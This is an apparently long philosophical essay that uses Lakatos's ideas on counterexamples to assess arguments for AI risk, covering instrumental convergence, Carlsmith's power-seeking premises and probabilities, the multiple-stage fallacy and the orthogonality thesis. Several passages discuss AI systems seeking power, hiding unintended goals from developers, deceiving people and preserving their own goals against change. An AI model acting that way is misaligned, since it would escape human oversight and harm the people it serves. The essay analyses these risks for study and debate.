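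The test is whether you can tell that a solid meets the condition without first checking the formula. It can't require that the claim be refutable, because a correct theorem has no counterexamples either. You can tell whether a solid is simple by working out whether it would flatten. If it also has simply-connected faces, you can get its total from the theorem without counting anything. Under the Perfect Definition, you have to count first to know whether the solid qualifies, so the theorem gives you no new information.

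### Does the revision teach anything new?

The pupil Omega worries that with each condition the teacher's method adds, the theorem becomes safer but covers fewer solids. Somebody who kept adding conditions could end up with a theorem that was certain but applied to almost nothing. Omega wants mathematicians to counteract this by looking for arguments that cover more cases.

Adrien-Marie Legendre's 1794 proof shows how examining an argument closely can recover cases that a restriction excluded. Legendre imagined a sphere around the solid and projected the solid's faces onto it from a point inside. In a small-print note, he restricted the result to convex solids. In 1809 Poinsot noticed that the proof works for any solid with an inside point from which the projected faces don't overlap, which includes infinitely many dented solids. Legendre's restriction had made the claim safer, but Poinsot's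 condition also showed why the proof worked.

Zeta, another pupil, goes further and asks for a deeper theorem that covers the old counterexamples too. This search led to the rule that each tunnel subtracts 2 from the total. The rule also gives a total of −2 for a frame with two holes, which the class had not yet considered.

A revision that teaches nothing new is less objectionable than one that fails any of the other tests. When Omega demands a theorem that covers every solid for which V − E + F = 2, the teacher asks why he should treat a more modest theorem as refuted. "All convex polyhedra satisfy Euler's formula" is a weak claim, but it doesn't mislead anyone if its author says how weak it is.

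### An example about agents

Here is how the tests might work for an argument about AI. The exchange is invented. Suppose somebody claims that all intelligent agents seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. A critic brings up the superintelligence whose only final goal is to do nothing. The defender could reply in several ways:

- "No *truly* intelligent agent would want to do nothing." If "intelligent" had until now meant being good at prediction and planning, as it does for Bostrom, the idle agent qualifies. The defender has changed the meaning without saying so.
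- "Then I'll define an intelligent agent as one that seeks power." This is open, but it is the Perfect Definition again.
- "Then I'll restrict the claim to AI systems that need at least a thousand computers to run." This is open, and it rules something out. But the number of computers plays no part in the argument, and an idle agent might need that many too.
- "I was assuming that power would help the agent to achieve its goal. It wouldn't help this one, so I'll restrict the claim to agents that it would help." This condition comes from the argument, and it suggests a question to ask about every other goal.

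The last reply is a legitimate revision, but the revised claim may still be false. Thorstad refuses to rob a bank even though the money would help him, and an agent with similar scruples could meet the new condition without seeking power. We can use the tests to judge whether a revision is honest and informative, but not whether it is true.

### The case for the monster-barrer

Delta denies that he has been changing the subject. "I do not contract concepts," he tells Alpha. "It is you who expand them." Pi later turns this into a serious defence, arguing that Delta kept the original meaning of "polyhedron" and the critics stretched it. When mathematicians first conjectured that the formula held for all polyhedra, they had ordinary solids such as prisms and pyramids in mind, and it does hold for those. The critics then applied the word to objects that its users had never considered, and claimed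 to have refuted the conjecture.

Beta answers that such cases may still advance knowledge. Thinking about the picture frame led the class to discover how tunnels change the total, whether or not Euler would have called the frame a polyhedron.

If Pi is right, Delta can't be guilty of silently changing the meaning of "polyhedron", because he didn't change it. So we need to know how people used the word before the counterexample appeared. The evidence Lakatos collects is mixed. Legendre defined a polyhedron in 1794 as any solid bounded by plane faces, and Euler had given a similar definition. The nested cubes fit this definition, so Delta changed it when he claimed that a polyhedron is a surface. The cylinder doesn't fit, because its side is curved, so in that case Gamma stretched the definition. But people can write down a definition that is broader than anything they are thinking of, and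 the evidence about what mathematicians had in mind favours Pi. Lakatos thinks Cauchy was unable to imagine a polyhedron that couldn't be inflated into a ball.

An orderly reconstruction of an argument isn't enough to settle what a particular person meant, which takes real historical evidence. Currie quotes a footnote in which Lakatos concedes that one of Pi's statements is "heuristically correct" but "historically false". Lakatos didn't mind, because he wanted to present an orderly course of reasoning.

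Cauchy's theorem about continuous functions shows how hard it can be to tell a rescue from an improvement. According to Currie, Lakatos later decided that Cauchy had not made a mistake in 1821, because he was working with an older theory of the number line. On this reading, the line includes points infinitely close to 1, and Cauchy required the functions to converge at those points too. The powers of x don't, so they were never a counterexample. The logician Feferman (1981), in *The Logic of Mathematical Discovery Vs. the Logical Structure of Mathematics*, is unconvinced. He points out that Cauchy defined infinitesimals as variables that shrink towards 0, and that nobody had a coherent theory of infinitely small numbers until Abraham Robinson produced one in the twentieth century. So whether Cauchy changed his theorem in 1853 depends on what he meant by "every point" in 1821.

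We can learn from history who changed a meaning, but not whether the change was worthwhile. Some changes clearly were worthwhile. Raising a number to the power of 3 means multiplying three copies of it together, a definition that makes no sense for a power of ½. Mathematicians extended the definition to fractions, and Ernst Schröder cited the success of this in 1862 when he argued for admitting star-shaped polygons. In 1893 Charles Hermite recoiled from the "lamentable plague" of functions that have no derivatives (roughly, functions whose graphs have no definite slope), but those functions helped to shape the modern theory of functions.

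Some concept-stretching would be pointless. Currie imagines somebody who insists that continuous functions are polyhedra, so that mathematicians have to work out what their faces and edges are. He doubts that any general rule separates interesting stretching from the "merely vexatious" kind. His best answer is that interesting stretching leads to interesting new conjectures, which he admits is "hardly a satisfactory answer". This test is also little help during a dispute, when nobody yet knows what the wider concept will lead to.

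### Popper, the later Lakatos and Flew

Karl Popper, a philosopher of science and a major influence on Lakatos, drew a similar distinction outside mathematics. He used the term "conventionalist stratagems" for ways of protecting a theory from any awkward observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his objection to "re-interpreting the theory ad hoc in such a way that it escapes refutation". In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Popper proposed that scientists should accept a new assumption only if it makes the theory more testable, which is a stricter version of asking whether the claim still rules something out. He also proposed that they should treat a theory with altered definitions as a new theory, which has much the same purpose as asking people to announce their changes.

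The characters in *Proofs and Refutations* use "ad hoc" as a general criticism of Delta's definitions, Beta's lists of exceptions and arbitrary lemmas like the one about 17 edges. In his later work on science, Lakatos distinguished three senses of the term. A change to a theory could be ad hoc because it predicted nothing new, because none of its new predictions had come true, or because it did not grow out of the guiding ideas of its research programme. The third sense resembles Lambda's complaint about the 17-edge lemma. The first two apply to claims about AI when people use those claims to forecast what AI systems will do.

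Lakatos also had a standard for work that predicts nothing. He thought an intellectual programme was degenerating if it solved "no other problems but those which one has oneself created". Rudolf Carnap, for example, set out to show how evidence can partly confirm scientific theories and ended up, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, with technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos's standard is useful for judging whether a long series of revisions to a conceptual argument has taught anybody anything.

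The best-known relative of monster-barring is the "no true Scotsman" move, which Antony Flew described in *Thinking About Thinking* (1975). A Scotsman reads about a sex offender in Brighton and says that no Scotsman would do such a thing. The next day he reads about a worse offender in Aberdeen, and says that no *true* Scotsman would do such a thing. He uses "true" the way Schläfli used "genuine". But he has a weaker case than Delta, because everybody knew that a man from Aberdeen could be a Scotsman, whereas mathematicians had not settled what a polyhedron was. Pi's defence applies only when a word's meaning was open, or when earlier usage supports the narrower meaning.

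### Objections to Lakatos's account

Feferman admires Lakatos's case studies but thinks Lakatos "plays only one tune on a single instrument". He points out that Lakatos examines only two cases in detail, and that a lot of mathematical progress, including imaginary numbers and group theory, did not start with a counterexample. He also asks how mathematics advanced before 1847, if that was when Seidel discovered the method.

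The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the general patterns are not peculiar to polyhedra, since Lakatos also found them in calculus. But Feferman had already counted that case. A better reply starts from Currie's complaint that Lakatos spent too much effort showing that his rules fit history and too little defending them on their merits. The four tests are for judging replies to counterexamples, so they could be good tests even if most mathematics develops in some other way.

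A more relevant objection from Feferman is that all of Lakatos's conjectures have the form "everything that is A is B", while mathematicians also make other kinds of claims, such as that for every whole number there is a larger prime. The orthogonality thesis has a similar form to the prime example, since it says that for more or less every pairing of intelligence and goal, there is a possible agent. The instrumental convergence thesis has a different form from either of these, because it allows exceptions. The tests can still apply to both theses, but only once we know what would count as a counterexample to each.

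Feferman also objects that Lakatos gives examples of improvement but no criterion for it. He thinks ordinary logic can provide one. A proof improves when it goes from inadequate to adequate, and adding a hidden lemma can make the premises imply the conclusion where previously they did not. Validity is an important part of the answer, but it can't be all of it. If the "hidden lemma" is simply that V − E + F = 2, the premises imply the conclusion because one of them is the conclusion. We still need to ask whether the added condition does more than restate the conclusion.

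Lastly, Feferman complains that nothing in Lakatos's account is specific to mathematics, since what Lakatos says about proofs would apply just as well to any "more or less convincing argument". This is a fair criticism of a philosophy of mathematics, but that generality is useful to anyone who wants to apply Lakatos's distinctions to arguments about AI.

In *Polyhedra and the Abominations of Leviticus* (1978), the sociologist David Bloor argued that responses to mathematical anomalies reflect social structure. He drew on the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who had connected how societies treat animals that fit no category with how they treat outsiders. In his account, close-knit groups that feel threatened from outside tend to bar monsters. Hierarchical groups with elaborate classifications tend to find a special place for them, and competitive, individualistic groups tend to welcome them as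 opportunities. If Bloor is right, Lakatos's favourite method is the habit of one kind of community and not simply the most rational choice.

Bloor may be right about why people respond as they do, but the causes of a response don't determine whether it is any good. Even if competition between academics explains why Seidel looked for the faulty step in Cauchy's proof, assuming uniform convergence still repairs the proof. This reply to Bloor is weaker when there is no proof to settle the matter, as is usual in debates about AI. People in those debates may easily see monster-barring in their opponents' revisions and clarification in their own, which is a reason to apply the same tests to both sides.

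### The four tests

1. Did the person who revised the claim say so, or do the same words now mean something else? If people disagree about the original meaning, look at how they used the words before the counterexample.
2. Does the new condition come from a step of the argument? Without the condition, somebody should be able to point to the step that fails.
3. Does the claim still rule something out? It should be possible to tell whether a case meets the condition without first checking whether the conclusion holds.
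4. Does the revision teach something new, such as why the exception arises or what to expect in other cases, or does it only shrink the claim?

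## What an added condition costs when the claim is a prediction

A mathematician who adds a condition to a theorem gives up only some generality. The theorem that every simple polyhedron with simply-connected faces satisfies V − E + F = 2 covers fewer solids than the original conjecture, but it is true, and would be even if nobody ever came across a solid that met its conditions. Adding a condition to a warning that advanced AI will seek power takes away more, because the warning is a prediction. If it applies only to AI systems of a certain kind, it gives us reason to expect trouble only if people are going to build such systems.

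Currie's symbols show the difference. The improved theorem was ∀x(P′x → Qx), or "everything that satisfies the proof's premises is Q". Nobody can infer from this alone that anything *is* Q. That takes a second statement:

∃x P′x

A geometer can defend "every x that is P′ is Q" without also claiming "there is at least one x that is P′". But if P′ means "meets the conditions of the argument" and Q means "seeks power", a forecaster needs both statements, and the second may be harder to defend than the first.

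This problem arises even in geometry, when someone uses a theorem to predict something. Suppose Lhuilier had bet that the next crystal in his friend's mineral collection would satisfy Euler's formula. The improved theorem would have helped him only if he also knew how likely the crystal was to have a cavity.

### A fifth test

The four general tests for revisions don't cover this cost, so predictions need a fifth test, which is whether there is any reason to think the condition will hold, apart from the fact that the argument fails without it.

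A defender can answer the idle superintelligence by restricting her claim to agents that would benefit from power. She passes the first four tests, but she now has to show that people will build such agents. For that she needs evidence about the world, such as what customers will pay for or how trained systems behave, rather than an analysis of the word "agent".

A claim that fails the fifth test may still be true and useful. For example, "If anyone builds this, expect trouble" is a good reason not to build it, even though it isn't a forecast.

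The test applies to reassuring claims too. Someone who says advanced AI will be safe as long as developers notice problems early has added a condition, and needs a reason to think developers will notice and respond.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, states his conditions openly and estimates how likely each is to hold. He makes no claim about intelligent agents in general. He considers only AI systems with three properties:

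- **Advanced capability.** They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning.** They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** Those models are good enough to represent what gaining or keeping power over people and the real world would lead to.

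He calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". A thermostat isn't one, because it doesn't plan. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, does plan, but its model of the world covers only the Go board, so it can't predict what it could do with more computers.

Carlsmith's second and third properties look like lemma-incorporation, though he doesn't make the comparison with Lakatos himself. He chose them to pick out the kind of thinking a system needs before the usefulness of power can affect its behaviour. In a reply to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, printed in Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he says he "crafted" the concept of strategic awareness for its role in the instrumental convergence argument. Without strategic awareness, the argument fails at an identifiable step, because a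 system that can't foresee what power would do for it has no reason to seek power.

He then has to argue that people will build APS systems, and that things will go wrong when they do. His six premises concern the period up to 2070:

| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
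| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

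The exact product is 5.14%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. He describes the estimate as "highly-unstable" and says he would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%, without giving a new figure for each premise.

Each figure is the probability of a premise given that the premises above it are true, so you can multiply the figures. Thorstad restates the premises without that condition. This suits his purposes, but you could multiply the probabilities of his versions only if the premises were independent.

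### How far one condition moves the total

Suppose you lower Carlsmith's probability for the third premise from 40% to 20%. If nothing else changes, the overall probability falls to 2.6%. Halving the probability of any other premise would have the same effect, and so would adding a seventh premise with a probability of 50%.

Small changes to several figures can also have a large combined effect. Raising the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% doubles the total to 10.4%, although none of them rises by more than 12 percentage points. Treating the first premise as certain while keeping the other original figures gives 7.9%. When Carlsmith tried low and high figures for all the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

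It's easy to count the same doubt twice when adding a condition. Suppose a critic points out that a system will do the damage described in the fourth premise only if its goals extend far enough into the future, and puts the chance that they do at 80%. Multiplying 5.1% by 80% would be a mistake, because Carlsmith had already listed limited time horizons among his reasons for giving the fourth premise only 65%. If he states the condition separately, the probability of the fourth premise *given* long-term goals should rise to about 81%, because 80% of 81% is 65%, and the total should stay at 5.1%.

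An added condition lowers a well-made estimate only if the estimator had overlooked it. This is the probabilistic version of Alpha and Gamma's dispute over whether the hidden lemmas had been in the proof from the start.

The total is also a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen in other ways. Carlsmith mentions that systems outside his definition might seek power, and that people might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Like the conditions from Cauchy's proof, his premises are sufficient but not necessary.

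### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some people think that arguments with many premises produce estimates that are far too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute where Soares works, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with an August 2015 forecast in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, or less than 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

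On this account, forecasters make three mistakes. They don't properly imagine that the earlier stages have already happened, so they don't ask what the world would have to be like for that to be true. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so adding stages to the list lowers the final estimate. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should use the method.

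Soares makes the same complaint about Carlsmith. If people give each of *n* premises a probability of about a half, the product will be about 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three, with Carlsmith's 5% in between. Soares's own figures for a three-premise version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His quick guesses for the six-premise version multiplied to 69%, and he took the difference as a sign that he was also prone to the fallacy.

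Carlsmith included the three-premise version in his appendix partly to check for this problem. He assigned the premises 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. If the number of premises had largely determined his answer, halving that number should have made the overall probability several times higher, but the probability hardly changed. This is weak evidence, though, because he was used to thinking in terms of six premises and had tried to keep the two versions consistent.

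An outcome tends to look unlikely when an argument gives a long list of conditions for it. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen. Soares shows how the same kind of argument can make survival look unlikely. Suppose humanity will survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers are competent and careful. If the probabilities are 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Soares doesn't endorse these figures. Carlsmith replies that humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions, so the argument depends on how likely they are to all be necessary.

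Carlsmith also replies more generally that some claims do have many parts. Winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark eats you is unlikely however you describe it. He thinks the skill lies in dividing an argument where its real uncertainties are. He also points out that using fewer premises can hide the conditions without removing them.

The opposite mistake is possible too. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* notes that if you list many ways for something to happen, slightly overestimate the probability of each and add them up, the total can be enormous. People rarely do this sum explicitly. They more often call the case for something "disjunctive" and leave the reader thinking it must be probable.

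*Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith 2023) reports estimates from a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. Their median probabilities for the six premises were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to about 0.2%. When they estimated the probability that all six were true, the median was 1%, five times as high. Yudkowsky and Soares would predict a difference in this direction, although a product of medians can differ from the median of people's overall estimates even if nobody makes a mistake.

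Correcting for the fallacy would not bring the superforecasters close to Soares, since even their direct estimate is far below his. They don't doubt that people will build the kind of system Carlsmith describes. They were more confident than he was about the first three premises and much less confident about the last three. On their estimates, his conditions on the *type* of system pass the fifth test well enough, and the weak points are in the later premises. Carlsmith did not move his own estimates far toward theirs, partly because their written arguments didn't persuade him and partly because he considers the sixth premise more a matter of ethics than of forecasting.

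The fallacy is a reason to choose probabilities more carefully, but it doesn't excuse anyone from supporting the conditions an argument needs. It should also make us wary of critics who keep demanding more conditions, since ten extra ones at 80% each would cut any estimate by almost nine-tenths. The second test, whether a condition comes from a step of the argument, gives some protection against this. A condition that follows from the existing ones doesn't lower the estimate, because its probability given them is 100%.

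### From possible systems to likely ones

Garfinkel objected that the classic arguments move too quickly from what most possible systems would do to what future systems will do, and he illustrated this with the aeroplane windows. In Lakatos's terms, the windows are a counterexample to the inference "most possible designs have this property, so the ones people build will have it". They expose a hidden lemma, that the building process doesn't favour designs without the property. This lemma is clearly false for aeroplanes, but it could still be true for AI.

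Garfinkel doubts this because, as he says in his interview with Lempel and colleagues, giving a system goals and making it capable are usually parts of the same work. He imagines developers training a robot to clean houses by rewarding it for removing dust. The robot might throw out dusty valuables and rip open cushions to get at the dust inside. The developers would see this long before the robot became superintelligent, and nobody would want to use it. To make a robot worth deploying, they would have to find better ways of conveying what they want.

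He admits this has limits. The effects of a city plan are much harder to judge than the state of a sofa, so a system that designs cities could seem to have the right goals when they are only nearly right. A system might also acquire goals its developers did not intend, and hide them. In 2020 he answered that if progress is gradual, people should see failed or minor attempts at deception before any catastrophic ones, and would then hopefully stop and fix the problem.

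That answer adds another condition, that people respond well to warnings, and the evidence for it is mixed. Soares points to the coronavirus pandemic, which he calls a 10-trillion-dollar warning about biological risks, and predicts that governments still won't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith finds this "fairly compelling", but suggests also looking at how societies reacted to the much smaller nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island.

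The hidden lemma also has some independent support. Carlsmith notes that current machine learning methods search for systems that perform well by some measure of behaviour, and that developers don't directly control or understand the objectives of the systems they find. Passengers can see an open window, but developers may not be able to tell the goal they wanted from a different one that also produces good behaviour during testing.

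### When "it needs further premises" is a concession

One reply to Garfinkel is that the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses were always correct as abstract claims. On this view, the early writers had a rough picture, others later added more detailed premises, and the only mistake was to treat the picture as the whole argument. Garfinkel agrees that neither thesis is false as people usually state it. He objects that many presentations treated the two as almost enough to establish a high risk, when they are nowhere near enough.

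Anyone who did present them that way concedes Garfinkel's point by giving this reply, and gives up the old argument, though not necessarily its conclusion. Bostrom's 2012 wording, with its "in principle" and "wide range", needs less defending. Carlsmith acknowledges that some people see a drift in the arguments over time, but says the basic idea has stayed much the same for him.

Whether the reply also improves the argument depends on which premises fill the gap. "The systems we build will be among those that seek power" would fill it, but only by restating the conclusion, as Alpha's Perfect Definition did. A premise about how training selects goals is better, because people can investigate it without first settling whether AI will seek power.

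The new premises should also affect how confident people are. Someone who was 90% sure of disaster because of the two theses, and is still 90% sure after agreeing that the argument needs several more premises, needs strong evidence for each of them. Carlsmith says he would feel "a *lot* less worried" if one or more of his premises turned out to be false. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) examines the evidence for claims closely related to his, as the fifth test requires. One of these claims is that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use, which researchers can study without waiting for a catastrophe.

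## The orthogonality thesis and its counterexamples

The orthogonality thesis blocks the inference from "this system is highly intelligent" to "this system will want good things". Unlike Carlsmith's premises, it isn't a forecast, so its defenders only have to show that the strange agents it allows are possible, not that anyone will build them. Their two main arguments for this are informal proofs in Lakatos's sense. This report sorts their replies using Lakatos's terms, which none of the writers discussed here uses.

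### Belief and desire

Bostrom draws support from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Two people may both believe that a train leaves at noon, but only the one who wants to catch it will hurry. The argument goes like this:

1. A more intelligent agent has more accurate beliefs and makes better plans.
2. No belief motivates an agent that lacks a relevant desire.
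3. So an agent can become more intelligent without changing what it ultimately wants.

The second step is the controversial lemma. Some philosophers think that certain beliefs, such as the belief that an act is wrong, are enough by themselves to motivate people. Bostrom gives three ways the orthogonality thesis could still hold if they are right. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override such beliefs, it might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs, or it might be so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires.

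Each fallback replaces the lemma with a weaker one, which is what Lakatos recommends when a case refutes a step but not the conclusion. But Bostrom says only that it "would suffice to assume" something like these fallbacks, and doesn't show that any of them is true.

### Swapping the goal and keeping the planner

Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), tries to show how one could construct the agents. A satnav finds routes equally well whichever address you type in, and Armstrong thinks planning in general is like that. He argues in stages:

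1. **In theory.** You can pair any measurable goal with a reward signal, which tells an agent how well it is doing. AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent, is about as good as any agent could be at maximising whatever reward signal you give it. No computer could run it, however.
2. **In the physical world.** Imagine asking an AIXI-like agent with some goal G to design a physically possible AI that pursues G. If the agent would succeed, then that AI can exist, even though its designer can't.
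3. **At human level.** Developers who could build a human-level AI could probably give it any goal that a human has ever had, and humans include saints and serial killers. They could extend the range by combining two programs, one that cares only about surviving and another that threatens to delete it unless it pursues G.
4. **Beyond human level.** Suppose someone builds an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions. Connect it to a human-level AI with goal G, which asks what each possible action would lead to and picks the best. Together they make a superintelligent agent with goal G.

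Armstrong says anyone who denies the thesis must believe that, for some goal, even a highly motivated society with a million years and vast resources would fail to build an efficient agent that pursues it. He admits his arguments don't "prove" the thesis for systems people could build, though he thinks they make it more likely.

The construction depends on at least three lemmas. Someone has to be able to specify the goal in a form the system can use. The planner's skill must not depend on which goal it pursues. And if a system becomes superintelligent by improving itself, its goal has to survive the process.

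### Strong and weak versions

People use "orthogonality" for several different claims, and a counterexample to one may not refute the others. Dung points out in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) that the case for AI risk may need only the claim that a superintelligence *could* have morally bad goals, which is much weaker than Bostrom's thesis.

| Version | What would refute it |
|---|---|
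| Any level of intelligence can go with any goal, without exception | One impossible pairing |
| Bostrom: more or less any level can in principle go with more or less any goal | A large class of impossible pairings |
| Armstrong, restricted: highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any goal that is not too complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence | A large class of impossible goals that meet both conditions |
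| Armstrong, weaker: high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals | Evidence that high intelligence rules out many goals |
| Dung: a superintelligence could have morally bad goals | Proof that every superintelligence must have good ones |

None of these implies that bad goals are *likely*.

### An agent that wants to be stupid

Bostrom imagines a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid. It would use its skill to get rid of that skill, which violates the lemma that a planner's skill doesn't depend on its goal. Armstrong adds the goal of impressing people who want you to be much less efficient. He accepts both as counterexamples: "The Orthogonality thesis, taken literally, is false." He then restricts the thesis to exclude goals that "intrinsically refer to the intelligence level of the agent".

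Armstrong's change is close to lemma-incorporation, because we can point to the step that fails. It isn't monster-barring, because he announces the change and accepts that wanting to be stupid is a real goal. But his condition doesn't quite match that step. It excludes an agent that wants to be as intelligent as possible, because the goal refers to the agent's own intelligence, even though such an agent would have no trouble staying intelligent. An agent that wants to destroy itself immediately won't stay intelligent for long, yet the condition allows it because its goal doesn't mention intelligence. De Jonquières's test goes wrong in much the same way with the plane.

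A better condition would be that pursuing the goal gives the agent no reason to give up its intelligence. This doesn't just restate the thesis, because you can check it by asking what a good plan for the goal would involve. Adding either condition weakens the argument about AI risk only slightly, because a superintelligence that promptly made itself stupid would not be a threat for long.

### Goals too complex to hold

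Bostrom's other exception is a simple mind without enough memory to hold a complex goal. Armstrong gives a version for intelligent agents, in which the goal takes "five planets worth of material" to describe. These cases refute the lemma that every goal has a usable specification, and Armstrong responds by requiring goals to be of "feasible complexity".

Limiting the orthogonality thesis to goals that an agent can store and consult is a straightforward example of lemma-incorporation, because the agent can't judge its plans by any other goal. This condition makes the thesis more worrying, if anything, because simple goals should be the easiest to build in if complexity is the obstacle. Bostrom says that an AI that counts grains of sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values.

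An agent can have a goal that is impossible to achieve. Armstrong notes that an intelligent agent could set out to disprove a basic rule of logic. It would soon realise that this required showing classical logic to be inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally attempted.

### Is "more or less any" a blank cheque?

Both exceptions fall under Bostrom's phrase "more or less any". Bostrom describes the exceptions he has in mind immediately before he states the thesis. He doesn't use the phrase to cover whatever exception turns up next, which would let defenders dismiss any counterexample. Even his critics Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, read the phrase as covering "paradoxes like goals that imply reducing intelligence" and not ethical limits.

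Armstrong is harder to defend against the charge of monster-barring. He turns the known exceptions into two explicit conditions but also keeps the phrase "more or less any", which must therefore cover something he hasn't named. He does say that orthogonality would be contradicted if there were large categories of goals that no superintelligence designed by humans could have, a claim he calls *Incompleteness*. "Large" is vague, and there is no agreed way to count goals. Still, if it turned out that no superintelligence could have cruel goals, a defender clearly couldn't use "more or less" to excuse the exception, because the thesis is supposed to exclude exactly that possibility.

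So the phrase is a legitimate exception as Bostrom uses it, but it would become a way to dismiss any counterexample if somebody extended it to a new class of goals without explaining why the argument fails for them.

### The objection from moral insight

The most serious objection is that a superintelligence would understand morality and therefore behave well. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, sets out what would have to be true:

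- There is an objectively true morality (moral realism).
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is.
- Any such agent that knows what it is will act on it (a strong form of what philosophers call moral internalism).

He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it. If true, it refutes both Hume's lemma and the orthogonality thesis, since no superintelligence could keep an immoral goal.

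Dung reports a 2020 survey in which 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 41% towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. The real figure is probably lower if, as Dung thinks, realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. That is still too much support to dismiss the objection as a confusion. However, many internalists believe only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither.

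The Tall Order wouldn't guarantee our safety either. Häggström recalls Bostrom's worry that the true morality might require maximising pleasure. A superintelligence that acted on it might convert all available matter, including us, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

Bostrom replies that an agent could have "impeccable instrumental rationality" while lacking the faculty needed to grasp moral facts. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Bostrom says this man may be irrational but could still be excellent at planning, which is all "intelligence" means here. He gives this definition in the same article in which he names the thesis, so he isn't changing the word's meaning to escape an objection, as Delta does when he shrinks a definition to keep out a monster. Bostrom does assume a further lemma, that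 an agent can lack the moral faculty and still be superb at everything else.

The standard counterexample to internalism is the amoralist, somebody who can write excellent ethics papers but doesn't care about doing the right thing. Strict internalists respond that the amoralist isn't making *genuine* moral judgements. Dung replies that they must then say the same of a superintelligence that announces that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Internalism is therefore compatible with such a machine. It implies only that the machine doesn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong, which Dung says is "not comforting".

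Here the critics of orthogonality are barring a monster. They can save the claim that everyone who judges an act wrong is motivated to avoid it by denying that anyone who lacks the motivation really judges the act wrong, just as Schläfli denied that certain counterexamples were "genuine" polyhedra. But then they can no longer use the claim to predict how a clever machine will behave.

Dung's reply works less well against the philosopher Peter Railton. Citing cognitive deficits in psychopaths, Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations may be so entangled that removing one would damage the other. Dung answers that the thesis separates intelligence from *goals*, not from moral *reasoning*, so a superintelligence could reason well about ethics without caring about it. This is a fair answer if Railton means only reasoning. But if "responding"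 to ethical considerations includes being moved by them, Railton is denying that a planner's skill is independent of its goals. Dung accepts that this kind of objection could succeed, since he says that critics of the thesis need to show that an agent must have particular goals in order to have or learn certain abilities.

There is some evidence on each side:

- Dung points out that developers can train systems to maximise almost any reward, including pointless ones such as a misleading game score. He takes the reward to determine the system's goal, which is too simple. Bales and colleagues describe a system that researchers trained to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters, and which went on collecting shields where there were no monsters. Neither result suggests that competence at games requires good goals. Dung leaves open whether the same is true of the much broader abilities of a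 superintelligence.
- Among humans, Armstrong lists brilliant scientists with very different morals, from the humanitarian Darwin to Shirō Ishii, whom he counts as genuinely evil. On the other side, Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great twentieth-century scientists supported the Nazis.

These observations about scientists are compatible. Aaronson's point suggests that intelligence and wickedness might not usually go together, but a few wicked geniuses are enough to show that they can. If Railton or Aaronson is right about what usually happens, that doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, but it weakens the argument for AI risk.

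### Goals that shift as the agent learns

An agent might begin with a bizarre goal and abandon it later. The usual answer is that an agent judges every action by its current final goal, including changing that goal. A paperclip maximiser considering a switch to ecosystem preservation would choose whichever option led to more paperclips, which would normally mean keeping its current goal.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above paperclips and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström replied that if it did, "its goal was not paperclip maximization after all". Its real goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something more worthwhile.

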